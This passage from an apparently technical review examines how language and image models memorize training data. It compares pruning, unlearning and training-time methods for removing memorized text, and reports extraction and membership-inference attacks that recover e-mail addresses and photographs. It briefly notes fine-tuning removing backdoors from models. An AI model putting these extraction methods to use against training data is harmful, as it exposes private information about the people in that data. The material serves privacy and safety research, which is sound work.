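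Fine-tuning on ordinary data removed the backdoors just as completely, and it lowered perplexity to 57.6. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject it because it was slow, taking about four times as long as BalancedSubnet in this test and about 40 times as long for the sequences with random changes. But the comparison is no evidence that deletion produces a better model than fine-tuning, and they did not test fine-tuning on larger models.

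For the larger models they used Pythia and 505 known passages for each model size. The model received 32 tokens and had to complete the next 40 exactly. (The unedited models failed on some passages because the list came from a study with a looser definition of memorization.)

| Method | Pythia 2.8B: recited | Perplexity | Time | Pythia 6.9B: recited | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
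| None | 53.5% | 21.98 | – | 89.3% | 19.46 | – |
| Deleting neurons by activation | 8.9% | 27.90 | 8 s | 7.1% | 25.53 | 21 s |
| Deleting weights one at a time (Greedy) | 4.4% | 32.35 | 2.1 h | 1.4% | 34.57 | 10.1 h |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.08 | 173 s | 3.2% | 29.41 | 415 s |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.02 | 89 s | 6.5% | 22.73 | 233 s |

Several methods removed at least as much memorized text as BalancedSubnet but damaged the models more. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by about 5% in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one.

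BalancedSubnet deleted roughly 2% to 10% of the Pythia models' weights, although Sakarvadia and colleagues describe the removal as precise. Most of the other weight-based methods deleted less than 0.01%. In the smaller model, 2% is 56 million weights. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, that many weights could store about 25 megabytes, while the 505 passages take up less than a tenth of a megabyte. The method evidently finds a large set of weights that recitation depends on and that the model can otherwise do without. This is useful, but it is not the same as finding where the passages are stored.

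All these results come from greedy decoding with the original prompts. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not try reworded prompts, sampling or further training on the edited models.

### Removing redundant attention heads

In an October 2026 preprint, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro show that pruning can suppress recitation without a list of memorized passages. They looked for attention heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary language modelling, removed them, and counted how many memorized passages the model still recited.

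They put a gate on every head, which either lets its output through or replaces it with zero. The model's weights stay fixed while a program adjusts the gates to minimize

max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + λ · (sum of gate values)

The first term is zero as long as closing gates doesn't raise the loss on a benchmark. The second term penalizes each open gate, so the program closes as many as it can without harming performance. The benchmark was either WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The researchers chose the gates using one part of each benchmark and measured performance on another.

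The table shows the results for WikiText-103. A passage counts as recited if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. The random control removed the same number of heads, and its figures are averages over five random selections.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, original | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
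| Perplexity, redundant heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| Passages recited, original | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages recited, redundant heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages recited, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

Removing random heads suppressed recitation about as well as removing the redundant ones, but it badly damaged the models, so the choice of heads matters for preserving language ability. It is harder to tell whether the redundant heads are specially connected to memorization, because a damaged model fails to recite for reasons unrelated to memory. A more informative control would remove other heads whose loss does equally little damage.

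With LAMBADA as the benchmark, the program removed a smaller, different set of heads (558 in GPT-2-XL), and recitations fell to 1,133. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads. The results fit that view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that almost any large change to the attention layers disrupts exact copying.

At least one set of random-control results for GPT-2-XL is also probably wrong. The paper gives identical counts for the two benchmarks at all three passage lengths, although one control removed 729 heads and the other 558. The Pythia controls don't have this problem.

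GPT-2-XL's perplexity surprisingly fell from 10.08 to 9.16 after pruning removed 61% of its heads, perhaps partly because the gates adapted the model to Wikipedia text. The paper reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so it doesn't show whether the model pruned for WikiText-103 could still do LAMBADA. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that pruning might also have harmed factual recall and the handling of long texts.

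### Sharp attention and confident predictions

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured attention saturation to explain the drop in recitation. They call a head's attention at a given position saturated if more than 95% of it goes to a single token. Theoretical work on simplified transformers suggests that such sharp attention lets a head retrieve one item instead of mixing information from many.

Memorized passages produced 1.40 times as many saturated cases as other passages in Pythia 2.8B, and 1.76 times as many in GPT-2-XL. Different attention heads were also more likely to concentrate on the same token when the passage was memorized. After pruning for WikiText-103, the saturation ratios fell to 1.22 in Pythia 2.8B and 1.32 in GPT-2-XL.

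Pruning also made the models' predictions less confident. Before pruning, the gap between the scores of Pythia 2.8B's two most probable tokens averaged 8.79 on memorized passages and 2.01 on others. The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up. Pruning reduced the gap on memorized passages to 3.60, or a factor of about 37, and hardly changed the gap on others. Lower confidence makes it more likely that a wrong token will rank first somewhere in a passage and end the recitation.

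Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not change saturation directly to test its effect on recitation, and their comparison passages were not matched for predictability. In Pythia 2.8B, saturation fell by 58.6% on memorized passages and by 52.5% on ordinary ones, so most of the decline was not specific to memorized passages. The remaining difference may contribute to the loss of recitation or merely accompany it.

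They also tested only greedy decoding, so a persistent user may be able to extract well over 473 passages by sampling. The MLP layers, which they didn't change, might still hold the text. The method switches heads off while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so the researchers describe it as a way to reduce recitation and don't claim that it makes the model unlearn anything.

### Confining memorization during training

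If memorized text is hard to separate from everything else a model has learned, developers could try to keep it separate from the start. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. They gave 10% of the training pictures a wrong label. A classifier can learn such a label only by memorizing it, so the share of these wrong labels it reproduces measures memorization.

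They first examined an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10. On average, disabling about five neurons (or whole channels, in convolutional layers) changed its answer for a mislabelled picture, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers. If so few neurons can hold a memorized label, a training procedure might be able to choose in advance which ones will hold it.

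Example-tied dropout keeps some neurons active for every picture and assigns each picture a small set of memorization neurons, which are also active when the model trains on that picture. After training, the developer switches off all the memorization neurons. On CIFAR-10, this step reduced accuracy on mislabelled training pictures from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on unseen pictures from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the pictures behind this fall were unusual, ambiguous or in fact mislabelled. According to Feldman's long-tail argument, a classifier would have to memorize examples of this kind.

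The method did not transfer well to text. When Sakarvadia and colleagues applied it to their small language models, the models reproduced no memorized text, but they also failed to learn the language. Their perplexity stayed above 500 throughout training, compared with about 60 for ordinary training.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, developed a version for language models. They first tested why deleting memorized text after training harms a model. They trained models on 20,000 children's stories and 100 other stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second experiment, the repeated material included strings of random tokens. Existing localization methods did less damage when removing the random strings than when removing the repeated stories. A repeated story resembles the other training text, so a model can memorize it partly with features that it also uses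 to predict stories in general. Deleting those features therefore also harms the model's general ability to predict stories. Ghosal and colleagues also proved that gradient descent favours such shared solutions in a simplified linear network.

Strictly separating the neurons also failed. When repeated stories could change only one group (the memorization neurons) and all other text could change only the rest (the general neurons), the model became worse at predicting unseen stories. Switching off the memorization neurons made it even worse, because the general neurons had learned while the memorization neurons were active and had come to depend on them.

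Memorization sinks are a less rigid arrangement. In the small-scale experiments, 70% of the neurons in the MLP layers are active for every document, and the other 30% form a pool of sink neurons. Each document has an identification number that determines which 30% of the pool is active every time that document appears, so each document uses 79% of the neurons in total. There are far fewer sink neurons than documents, so documents share them in different combinations.

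The method relies on the shared neurons partly forgetting a document between its appearances, as training on many other documents overwrites some of what they have memorized. The document's sink neurons are inactive for much of this time, so they retain more. When the document appears again, the loss on it is already low, so the repetition changes the shared neurons less than it otherwise would. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool of sink neurons.

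Ghosal and colleagues tested the design on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on general web text with some repeated stories. After they deleted the sinks, the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories was at least 50% smaller than with standard training. The models did about as well on unseen stories as models with standard training, and at least as well as models trained without the duplicates, so they had kept what they learned from the repetition.

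Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and unseen text can prevent most recitation without removing all trace of a passage. Suppose the loss is 2 per token on unseen text and 0.01 on a memorized passage. The midpoint is about 1, which gives a 50-token passage a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Nobody could extract it by repeated sampling, but it would still be far more probable than an unseen passage of the same length, which has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The average loss can also rise while the model still recites some individual passages. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss and did not count recitations, and they leave resistance to adversarial extraction for future work.

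The method also requires the developer to recognize copies of the same document before training. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had inconsistent identification numbers, but at 50% it isolated the text less effectively. It also can't help with models that already exist.

Another way to prevent memorization is Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training loss so that the model is never trained to predict them. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models, used it for versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports no more overlap between the models' output and the true continuation than for unrelated books, even when a text had appeared 128 times in training and the prompt contained 5,000 tokens. Goldfish loss was tested at a much larger scale than sinks, but it also has to be used before the model memorizes anything.

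### Does unlearned text come back?

Testing with a single prompt can overstate how much memorized text has been removed from a model, as Huang and colleagues showed by altering the prompts. After fine-tuning to forget, GPT-Neo 125M reproduced 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts, but 56% from the best variants of those prompts. Pruning held up better in these tests, so they don't show that BalancedSubnet would fail.

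*Leak@k* (2025) points out that most evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding, and argues that unlearned models still leak information when their outputs are sampled. In one of its examples, the model becomes much more confident about the rest of a sensitive answer once random sampling has picked the first correct token. An edit that suppresses only the start of an answer can therefore leave most of it intact.

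Further training is the most demanding of these tests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a *Harry Potter* novel, then fine-tuned it on newly written descriptions of the characters. The model began to produce the passage again, although the new text did not contain it. Other researchers restored unlearned knowledge about business by training on questions from unrelated fields such as chemistry. The paper attributes much of this effect to similar sentence structure in the new and forgotten text, which means that training on either changes the weights in much the same direction.

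Some trace of text that returns this easily must have remained in the weights, because the fine-tuning data didn't supply it. But many of these experiments test factual answers, which a model can give in its own words, and most of the methods fine-tune a model instead of pruning it. Neither Sakarvadia and colleagues nor Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro retrained their pruned models, so it is unknown how quickly the memorized text would return.

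Developers of newer unlearning methods have responded by testing for relearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a fine-tuning method, JensUn. The researchers used JensUn to remove facts about five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. After 1,000 training steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three correctly. Storing the weights at lower precision can also bring back unlearned material, but it restored none here. A competing method designed to resist relearning did much worse in a test with unrelated questions, where its worst-case accuracy on the forgotten material rose to 58%.

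*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how unlearning methods update a model's weights, treating each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. The researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the removed data and measured how easily the models then reproduced the removed answers. The new updates reduced this recovery with every unlearning method tested. In the best case, recovery stayed close to that of a control model that had never trained on the removed data. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that easy relearning is a weakness of particular methods, which better methods can reduce.

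A method can also stop recitation while leaving a broader resemblance to the text. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on literary works and then applied negative preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to make chosen text less probable. The models' output became less similar to the works, but it was still more similar to them than it had been before fine-tuning. It also became less similar to the works the models were supposed to keep.

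A model can stop producing memorized text and still retain traces of it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained eight small models to memorize one secret string each, then tried to make them unlearn it. Four stopped producing their string, but a simple classifier could still detect the memorized string from the internal activations of all eight. The paper cautions that the classifier's task was very easy because each model had only one secret, so its success doesn't show how much of the string could be recovered.

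## Does the difference come from the data or from the way the model generates?

Stable Diffusion learned from images and generates by removing noise, while Pythia learned from text and generates by predicting the next token. If they memorize differently, either the data or the generation method could be the reason. Two kinds of hybrid model help separate these explanations. Image autoregressive models turn a picture into tokens and predict them in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. Diffusion language models start with every token hidden and fill them in over several steps.

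In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tried to extract photographs from image autoregressive models. For text, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo and colleagues) compares a diffusion model with an autoregressive model of the same size.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Stable Diffusion 1.4: 94 images, using 350,000 captions | Diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters: 16 of 3,000 e-mail addresses |
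| Predicting tokens in sequence | VAR-d30: 698 images, using the opening tokens of 5,000 images | Autoregressive model with 1.1 billion parameters: 213 of 3,000 e-mail addresses |

Within a column the kind of data stays the same, so a difference between the two cells suggests an effect of the generation method. The autoregressive model leaked more in both columns, but the image column is much weaker evidence than the text column because its two models had different training sets and the attackers gave them different amounts of help. The table can't show the effect of the data, because that would mean comparing along a row, and an e-mail address and a photograph aren't comparable units.

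### Image models that predict tokens

Like Stable Diffusion, an image autoregressive model works on pictures that an autoencoder has compressed. In most designs, the autoencoder also replaces each vector of the compressed picture with an entry from a fixed codebook. This turns the picture into a sequence of tokens, which a transformer learns to predict.

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested three designs. RAR predicts 256 tokens one after another. VAR works in ten rounds, from a very coarse version of the picture to the full resolution, and predicts all the tokens for one resolution in each round. MAR has no codebook and uses a small diffusion module to generate continuous vectors. All three were trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and take a class label instead of a caption as their prompt.

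The attack resembles discoverable extraction from language models. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran every training image through each model once to measure how well it predicted the image's tokens. They kept the five best-predicted images of each class, 5,000 per model. They then gave the model the opening tokens of each candidate (30 for VAR and RAR, 5 for MAR), let it complete the image, and counted the result as a copy if the SSCD score was at least 0.75.

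The largest VAR model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 training images, while RAR-XXL reproduced 36 and MAR-H reproduced 5. VAR-d30 reproduced one image from the class label alone. Longer prefixes produced more matches, but the models also began to reproduce validation images, which they had never seen, so the researchers stopped at the lengths above. The copies looked nearly identical to the originals, but none matched token for token, so the exact-match test used for text would have counted zero.

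The 698 images extracted from VAR are 14% of the candidates and about 0.05% of ImageNet. Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast this with the attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which generated 175 million pictures to find a few dozen copies in Stable Diffusion. Much of the difference arises because the attacker starts with VAR's opening tokens, which already describe the whole picture at low resolution.

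Attackers can give a diffusion model part of a picture too. Wang and Asokan (2026) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* also describes an attack that masks regions of images. The diffusion models filled in those regions more faithfully for training images than for other images. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same part of the same training images, but Kowalczuk and colleagues didn't run one.

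### Model size and the choice of attack

Membership inference tests whether a given image was in the training set. It allows a better comparison because Kowalczuk and colleagues could also run it on eight diffusion models trained on ImageNet. Their test for VAR and RAR measures how much the class label raises the probability of an image's tokens, since the label helps more with images the model has seen. The table shows the share of training images that each test detected while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen images. Guessing would detect 1%. The tailored column gives the best result from attacks designed for each type of model, and the last column gives the result of one simple test based only on the training loss.

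| Model | Type | Parameters | Tailored attack | Loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d20 | Autoregressive | 600 million | 9.26% | 1.67% |
| VAR-d24 | Autoregressive | 1.0 billion | 25.39% | 2.19% |
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | 2.1 billion | 94.57% | 4.95% |
| RAR-XL | Autoregressive | 955 million | 26.14% | 3.40% |
| RAR-XXL | Autoregressive | 1.5 billion | 49.80% | 5.73% |
| MAR-H | Autoregressive with diffusion module | 942 million | 3.40% | 1.61% |
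| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 6.38% | 0.95% |
| DiMR-G/2R | Diffusion | 1.06 billion | 1.16% | 0.85% |

Across all 19 models, the detection rate correlated much more strongly with size (0.87) than with being autoregressive (0.38). In the headline comparison, VAR-d30 reaches 94.57% and SiT-XL/2, the diffusion model with the highest rate, reaches 6.38%, but VAR-d30 has three times as many parameters. VAR-d20, which is slightly smaller than SiT-XL/2, reaches only 9.26%. At about 1 billion parameters the gap is wider, with roughly 25% for VAR and RAR and about 1% for the diffusion model.

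Model size also matters when comparing extraction counts. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted only five images from MAR-H, but they extracted none from RAR-XL or VAR-d24, which are about as large. MAR-H was the only one of the three with a diffusion module, and it yielded images even though it had the shortest prefix. The researchers see the module as a promising source of protection, but MAR-H's low membership rate is better evidence for this than its extraction count.

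The loss-only test was meant to rule out the possibility that the difference arises only because researchers have found better attacks on autoregressive models. Under this test, the difference is in the same direction but much smaller. The test is also less sensitive for diffusion models. An autoregressive model's loss combines its predictions for all the tokens, while the test measured a diffusion model's loss at one random noise level with one random sample of noise, which makes the result very erratic.

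A detection rate may be low only because no one has found a better attack yet. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) raised the AUC of membership inference on the diffusion language model LLaDA after fine-tuning from 0.819 to 0.902 by choosing more carefully which tokens to hide. Their attack reached only 0.609 without access to the model from before fine-tuning.

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three reasons why autoregressive image models might leak more. These models expose the probability of each token, their many predictions give an attacker many separate clues, and they learn from every token of an image at each training step, while a diffusion model learns from one noisy version. The first two reasons make memorization easier to detect, and only the third concerns how much a model memorizes. To support the third, the researchers say that RAR learns from more separate predictions per image than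 VAR and leaks more at similar sizes, citing RAR-L and VAR-d20. But after they corrected an error in their VAR results in February 2026, VAR-d20 had a slightly higher detection rate than RAR-L (9.26% against 8.66%).

Extra repetition can't explain why VAR and RAR leaked more than SiT-XL/2, because VAR-d30 passed through ImageNet 350 times and RAR 400 times, while SiT-XL/2 did so about 1,400 times. Repetition does limit how far the counts of leaked images apply to other generators, since hundreds of passes over a fairly small collection encourage any model to memorize. Kowalczuk and colleagues couldn't test models with larger training sets because the developers haven't fully disclosed what was in those sets. The type of prompt may also matter, since a version of the smallest VAR model trained on captions instead of class labels had twice the detection rate (6.11% against 3.05%).

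### Neurons that respond to one image

Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, looked for the parts of VAR and RAR that take part in copying. They used UnitMem, a measure of how selectively a neuron responds to a single training image:

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's highest activation for any image, and μ_rest is its average activation for the other images. A neuron with an activation of 0.9 for one image and an average of 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8, while one with 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.11. The researchers calculated the score for the hidden neurons of each MLP, using a random 1% of ImageNet.

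In VAR, the most selective neurons were in the early blocks while the model generated coarse versions of an image, and in deeper blocks as the resolution increased. In RAR, they were in the middle and later blocks, though the researchers measured RAR only while it predicted the last token of an image. Two models that both predict tokens in sequence can therefore have their selective neurons in different places.

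To test whether these neurons matter, Kasliwal and colleagues halved the weights of the most selective ones and repeated the extraction attack.

| Model | Neurons changed | Images extracted before | After | FID before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | Top 10% | 672 | 110 | 1.97 | 2.58 |
| RAR-XXL | Top 5% | 75 | 26 | 1.48 | 5.12 |

In VAR-d30, the change prevented 84% of the copies and reduced image quality modestly. In RAR-XXL, it prevented 65%, but FID more than tripled, so general damage to the model may explain part of the effect.

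Kasliwal and colleagues chose the neurons using a random 1% of ImageNet, which would contain only about seven of the 672 images that VAR-d30 reproduced, so they chose most of the neurons for their response to other pictures. The result suggests that selective neurons as a group help the model to copy, but it doesn't link any extracted image to particular neurons. They repeated the attack only with the original kind of prefix, so other inputs might still recover the images, as optimized embeddings did with pruned diffusion models.

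Kasliwal and colleagues used the same code as Kowalczuk and colleagues, but their starting figure for RAR-XXL was 75 extracted images instead of 36. They explain that the original experiment ran on several machines in parallel and left out some samples. The count for VAR-d30 hardly changed (672 against 698), but the RAR figure is evidently uncertain by about a factor of two.

### Text models that fill in hidden tokens

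During training, a diffusion language model hides a random share t of a text's tokens and predicts them from those still visible:

loss = (1/t) · Σ −log q(hidden token | visible tokens)

The program draws a new t each time, so the model trains both on texts with a few hidden tokens and on texts that are almost entirely hidden. To generate text, the model starts with every position after the prompt hidden. At each step it predicts all the hidden tokens, keeps some of them (usually those to which it assigns the highest probability), and uses these as context for the next step.

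Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same web text with the same tokenizer and amount of computation. They then trained both models for one pass over the Enron e-mails. To test memorization, they gave each model the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 e-mail addresses in the e-mails and checked whether it produced the address exactly. They measured (n, p)-discoverable extraction with n = 10,000 tries.

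At p = 50%, the autoregressive model leaked 213 addresses and the diffusion model leaked 16. At p = 99%, the counts were 139 and 7. The autoregressive model also leaked five phone numbers at p = 50%, while the diffusion model leaked none. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the two models are the same size and were trained on the same data.

However, equal computation doesn't make the models equally good at language. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), diffusion models do substantially worse than autoregressive ones when both see their training data only once. Huang and colleagues found that better language models memorize more, so the diffusion model may have leaked less partly because it was weaker.

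Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, which has seven times as many parameters and was pretrained on about 150 times as much text. It leaked 179 addresses, still fewer than the small autoregressive model did. This makes it less likely that model weakness alone explains the difference, although LLaDA's original training data isn't public.

### More steps, more exact copies

The number of steps has a large effect on what a diffusion language model reproduces. When LLaDA-8B had to fill in a whole address in one step, it leaked 9 addresses instead of 179. Luo and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the probability of recovering every hidden token in a single try:

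p_z = Π (over steps) Π (over tokens filled in at that step) q(correct token | tokens visible before the step)

When a model fills in several tokens at the same step, it chooses each one without knowing the others. Suppose two tokens of an address are hidden, and the model gives the correct token in each position a probability of 0.5 based on the surrounding text. If it fills in both at once, the probability that both are correct is 0.25. If it fills in one first, and the correct token there raises the probability of the other to 0.9, the probability that both are correct is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45.

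The theorem assumes that seeing more correct tokens never makes the model less likely to predict the remaining ones correctly. Splitting a step into smaller steps, while keeping the tokens in the same order, gives every token at least as much correct context as before. No factor in the product can then fall, so the probability of an exact copy can't fall either.

The assumption is plausible for memorized text but not always true. For example, a model that has memorized an address in New Haven might give "York" a higher probability than "Haven" once "New" is revealed. Luo and colleagues tested the conclusion on 200 patterns of hidden tokens, with 10,000 generations per pattern at each of five step counts. The rate of exact recovery typically rose with the number of steps. They had chosen patterns that the model could recover fairly often in one step, so the test doesn't cover weakly memorized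 text.

Luo and colleagues treat autoregressive generation, which produces one token per step in a fixed order, as the limiting case and suggest that it marks the upper limit for exact memorization. But the theorem only compares different numbers of steps within the same model. The small diffusion model was already filling in one token per step when it leaked 16 addresses, and it leaked none when it filled in all the tokens in a single step. The number of steps therefore can't explain the gap between the two models, 16 addresses against 213. The cause must be what they learned during training or the order in which they fill in the tokens.

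The difference more likely comes from how the models are trained. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, and the test requires the same thing, with 100 preceding tokens given. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. If an address has ten tokens, the chance that a training step hides all ten and shows all 100 tokens before them is far below one in a trillion. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the form of the test may account for part of the difference.

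### Giving the model the text on both sides

Wang and Asokan tested how much the result depends on giving the model only the text before an address. They fine-tuned an autoregressive model, LLaMA-2-7B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for five passes over 10,000 Enron e-mails. They imagined an attacker who obtains a redacted copy of the training data, for example after a court orders its release, and asks the model to fill in the redacted parts.

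An autoregressive model predicts each token only from the text before it, but an attacker can use the text after a gap to choose among the model's guesses. Wang and Asokan generated 16 candidates with LLaMA-2 and chose the one that made the whole passage most probable. The table shows the share of e-mail addresses each model recovered.

| Model | Text before the address | Text on both sides |
|---|---|---|
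| LLaMA-2-7B (autoregressive) | 35.9% | 49.9%, best of 16 candidates |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 16.3% | 40.5% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 2.9% | 10.8% |

When the models were given only the preceding text, the autoregressive model again leaked the most, which supports the direction of Luo's result. But LLaMA-2 leaked only about twice as much as LLaDA, rather than thirteen times as much, and the gap shrinks further when both models can use the text on both sides. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA filled in only 1.4% of the addresses, so the 40.5% after fine-tuning must come almost entirely from memorizing the e-mails.

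Wang and Asokan call the comparison exploratory because the three models differ in design and earlier training. Dream and LLaDA are both diffusion models, but Dream recovered far fewer addresses. When the researchers hid phone numbers instead, Dream recovered more than LLaDA (35.8% against 28.9%). Differences between models that use the same generation method can evidently be as large as differences between methods.

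They also found that LLaDA recovered more addresses with more steps, as the theorem predicts. But it recovered fewer when they made it generate text in small blocks from left to right than when it could fill in the gaps in any order. Left-to-right generation therefore doesn't recover the most for every model. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds the order fixed.

### What the generation method changes

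The text experiments suggest that an autoregressive model memorizes more readily than a diffusion model under the same conditions, and that this comes more from how it is trained than from writing one token at a time. A diffusion language model may also memorize later rather than less. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that after many passes over the same text, autoregressive models began to do worse on unseen text while diffusion models continued to improve. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that small diffusion language models also copy text when trained for long enough.

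*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion models' advantage on repeated data to the random hiding of tokens during training, so the advantage may not depend on denoising itself. Autoregressive models did as well or better when the researchers trained them with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. These experiments measured performance on unseen text, not extraction, so they show only that the two kinds of model overfit at different rates. Goldfish loss, which also withholds tokens during training, gives more direct evidence that the training signal affects memorization, since it largely prevented copying in the autoregressive Apertus models. If the training signal explains the difference, developers could reduce memorization without giving up next-token prediction.

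For images, the same conclusion is still tentative. Only Kasliwal and colleagues appear to have repeated the extraction experiment, and two of them had worked on the original. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (August 2026) reports that research on protecting intellectual property has focused far less on autoregressive image models than on diffusion models, and that it is unclear whether the two have the same weaknesses.

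The image experiments offer some evidence that the data matter regardless of the model's design. Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted the same five photographs from both VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL. If each model had memorized a random selection of ImageNet, the expected overlap would have been about 0.02 images. Many of the extracted pictures had unusual backgrounds or were badly cropped, which may have made them easier to single out. But RAR-XXL also reproduced 31 images that the attack didn't extract from VAR-d30, so the two models memorized largely different pictures from the same training data.

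## Is there one mechanism behind memorization in images and text?

The hybrid models suggest that memorization depends on the model as well as the data. Still, image generators and language models share some causes of memorization, above all repetition, and they might also share ways of storing and reproducing examples. One proposal is that memorized examples occupy directions in the weights that little else uses. Another treats generation as recall from an associative memory. Both kinds of model might also copy training examples when the prompt controls their output too strongly.

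### Flat directions in the weights

Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move away from their trained values. If the curvature in some direction is h, moving the weights a distance δ in that direction raises the loss by about ½hδ². A move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss where h = 100, but 0.025 where h = 5. Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorized example rises unusually sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reproducing the example exactly.

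In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues argue that directions that are sharp for a single memorized item become relatively flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model has memorized 100 items, and the loss on each has curvature 100 in a direction of its own and none in the directions of the other 99. Averaged over all the items, the curvature in each private direction is 100/100, or 1. Suppose the loss on every item also has curvature 5 in one shared direction, so the average there is 5. The private direction is then 20 times as sharp as the shared one for a single item, but only a fifth as sharp on average. Deleting the directions that are flattest on average should therefore remove memorized items and spare what many examples have in common.

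Calculating the curvature in every direction is impossible for a large model, because a matrix of 10 million weights has 10¹⁴ second derivatives. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For each weight matrix W, a program records the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, and averages their products:

A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

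Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern of input activity, and its eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strong that pattern is on average. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern at the output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much the loss depends on it. Each pair of patterns defines a weight direction uᵢvⱼᵀ, whose curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ. A direction is therefore flat if its input pattern is weak or rare, or if its output pattern seldom affects the loss.

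To edit the model, the program writes W as a sum of these directions, keeps those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They then tested whether the model, given 64 tokens of a passage from its training data, still produced the next 48 exactly, and whether it still completed the last eight tokens of historical quotations. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which had trained on a list of other memorized passages, and with an edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the components of W by size without using any data.

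| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed quotations that nobody had listed for removal, while BalancedSubnet mostly left them in place. This is good evidence that many memorized texts depend on the same broad class of weight directions. But the SVD edit, which uses no curvature information, worked about as well, so the result for this model doesn't show that curvature is what matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may partly coincide. The 1-billion-parameter model gives somewhat better support for the role of curvature, since K-FAC left 27.7% of quotations and SVD left 39.6%, at similar perplexity. The researchers had used known memorized passages to choose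 which layers to edit.

The edit damaged other abilities unevenly. The model scored 95% to 106% of its original result on tests of logical reasoning, and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It scored only 74% to 86% when it had to recall the facts itself, and 66% to 74% in mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among recalled facts, accuracy fell most on those that are rarely mentioned. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

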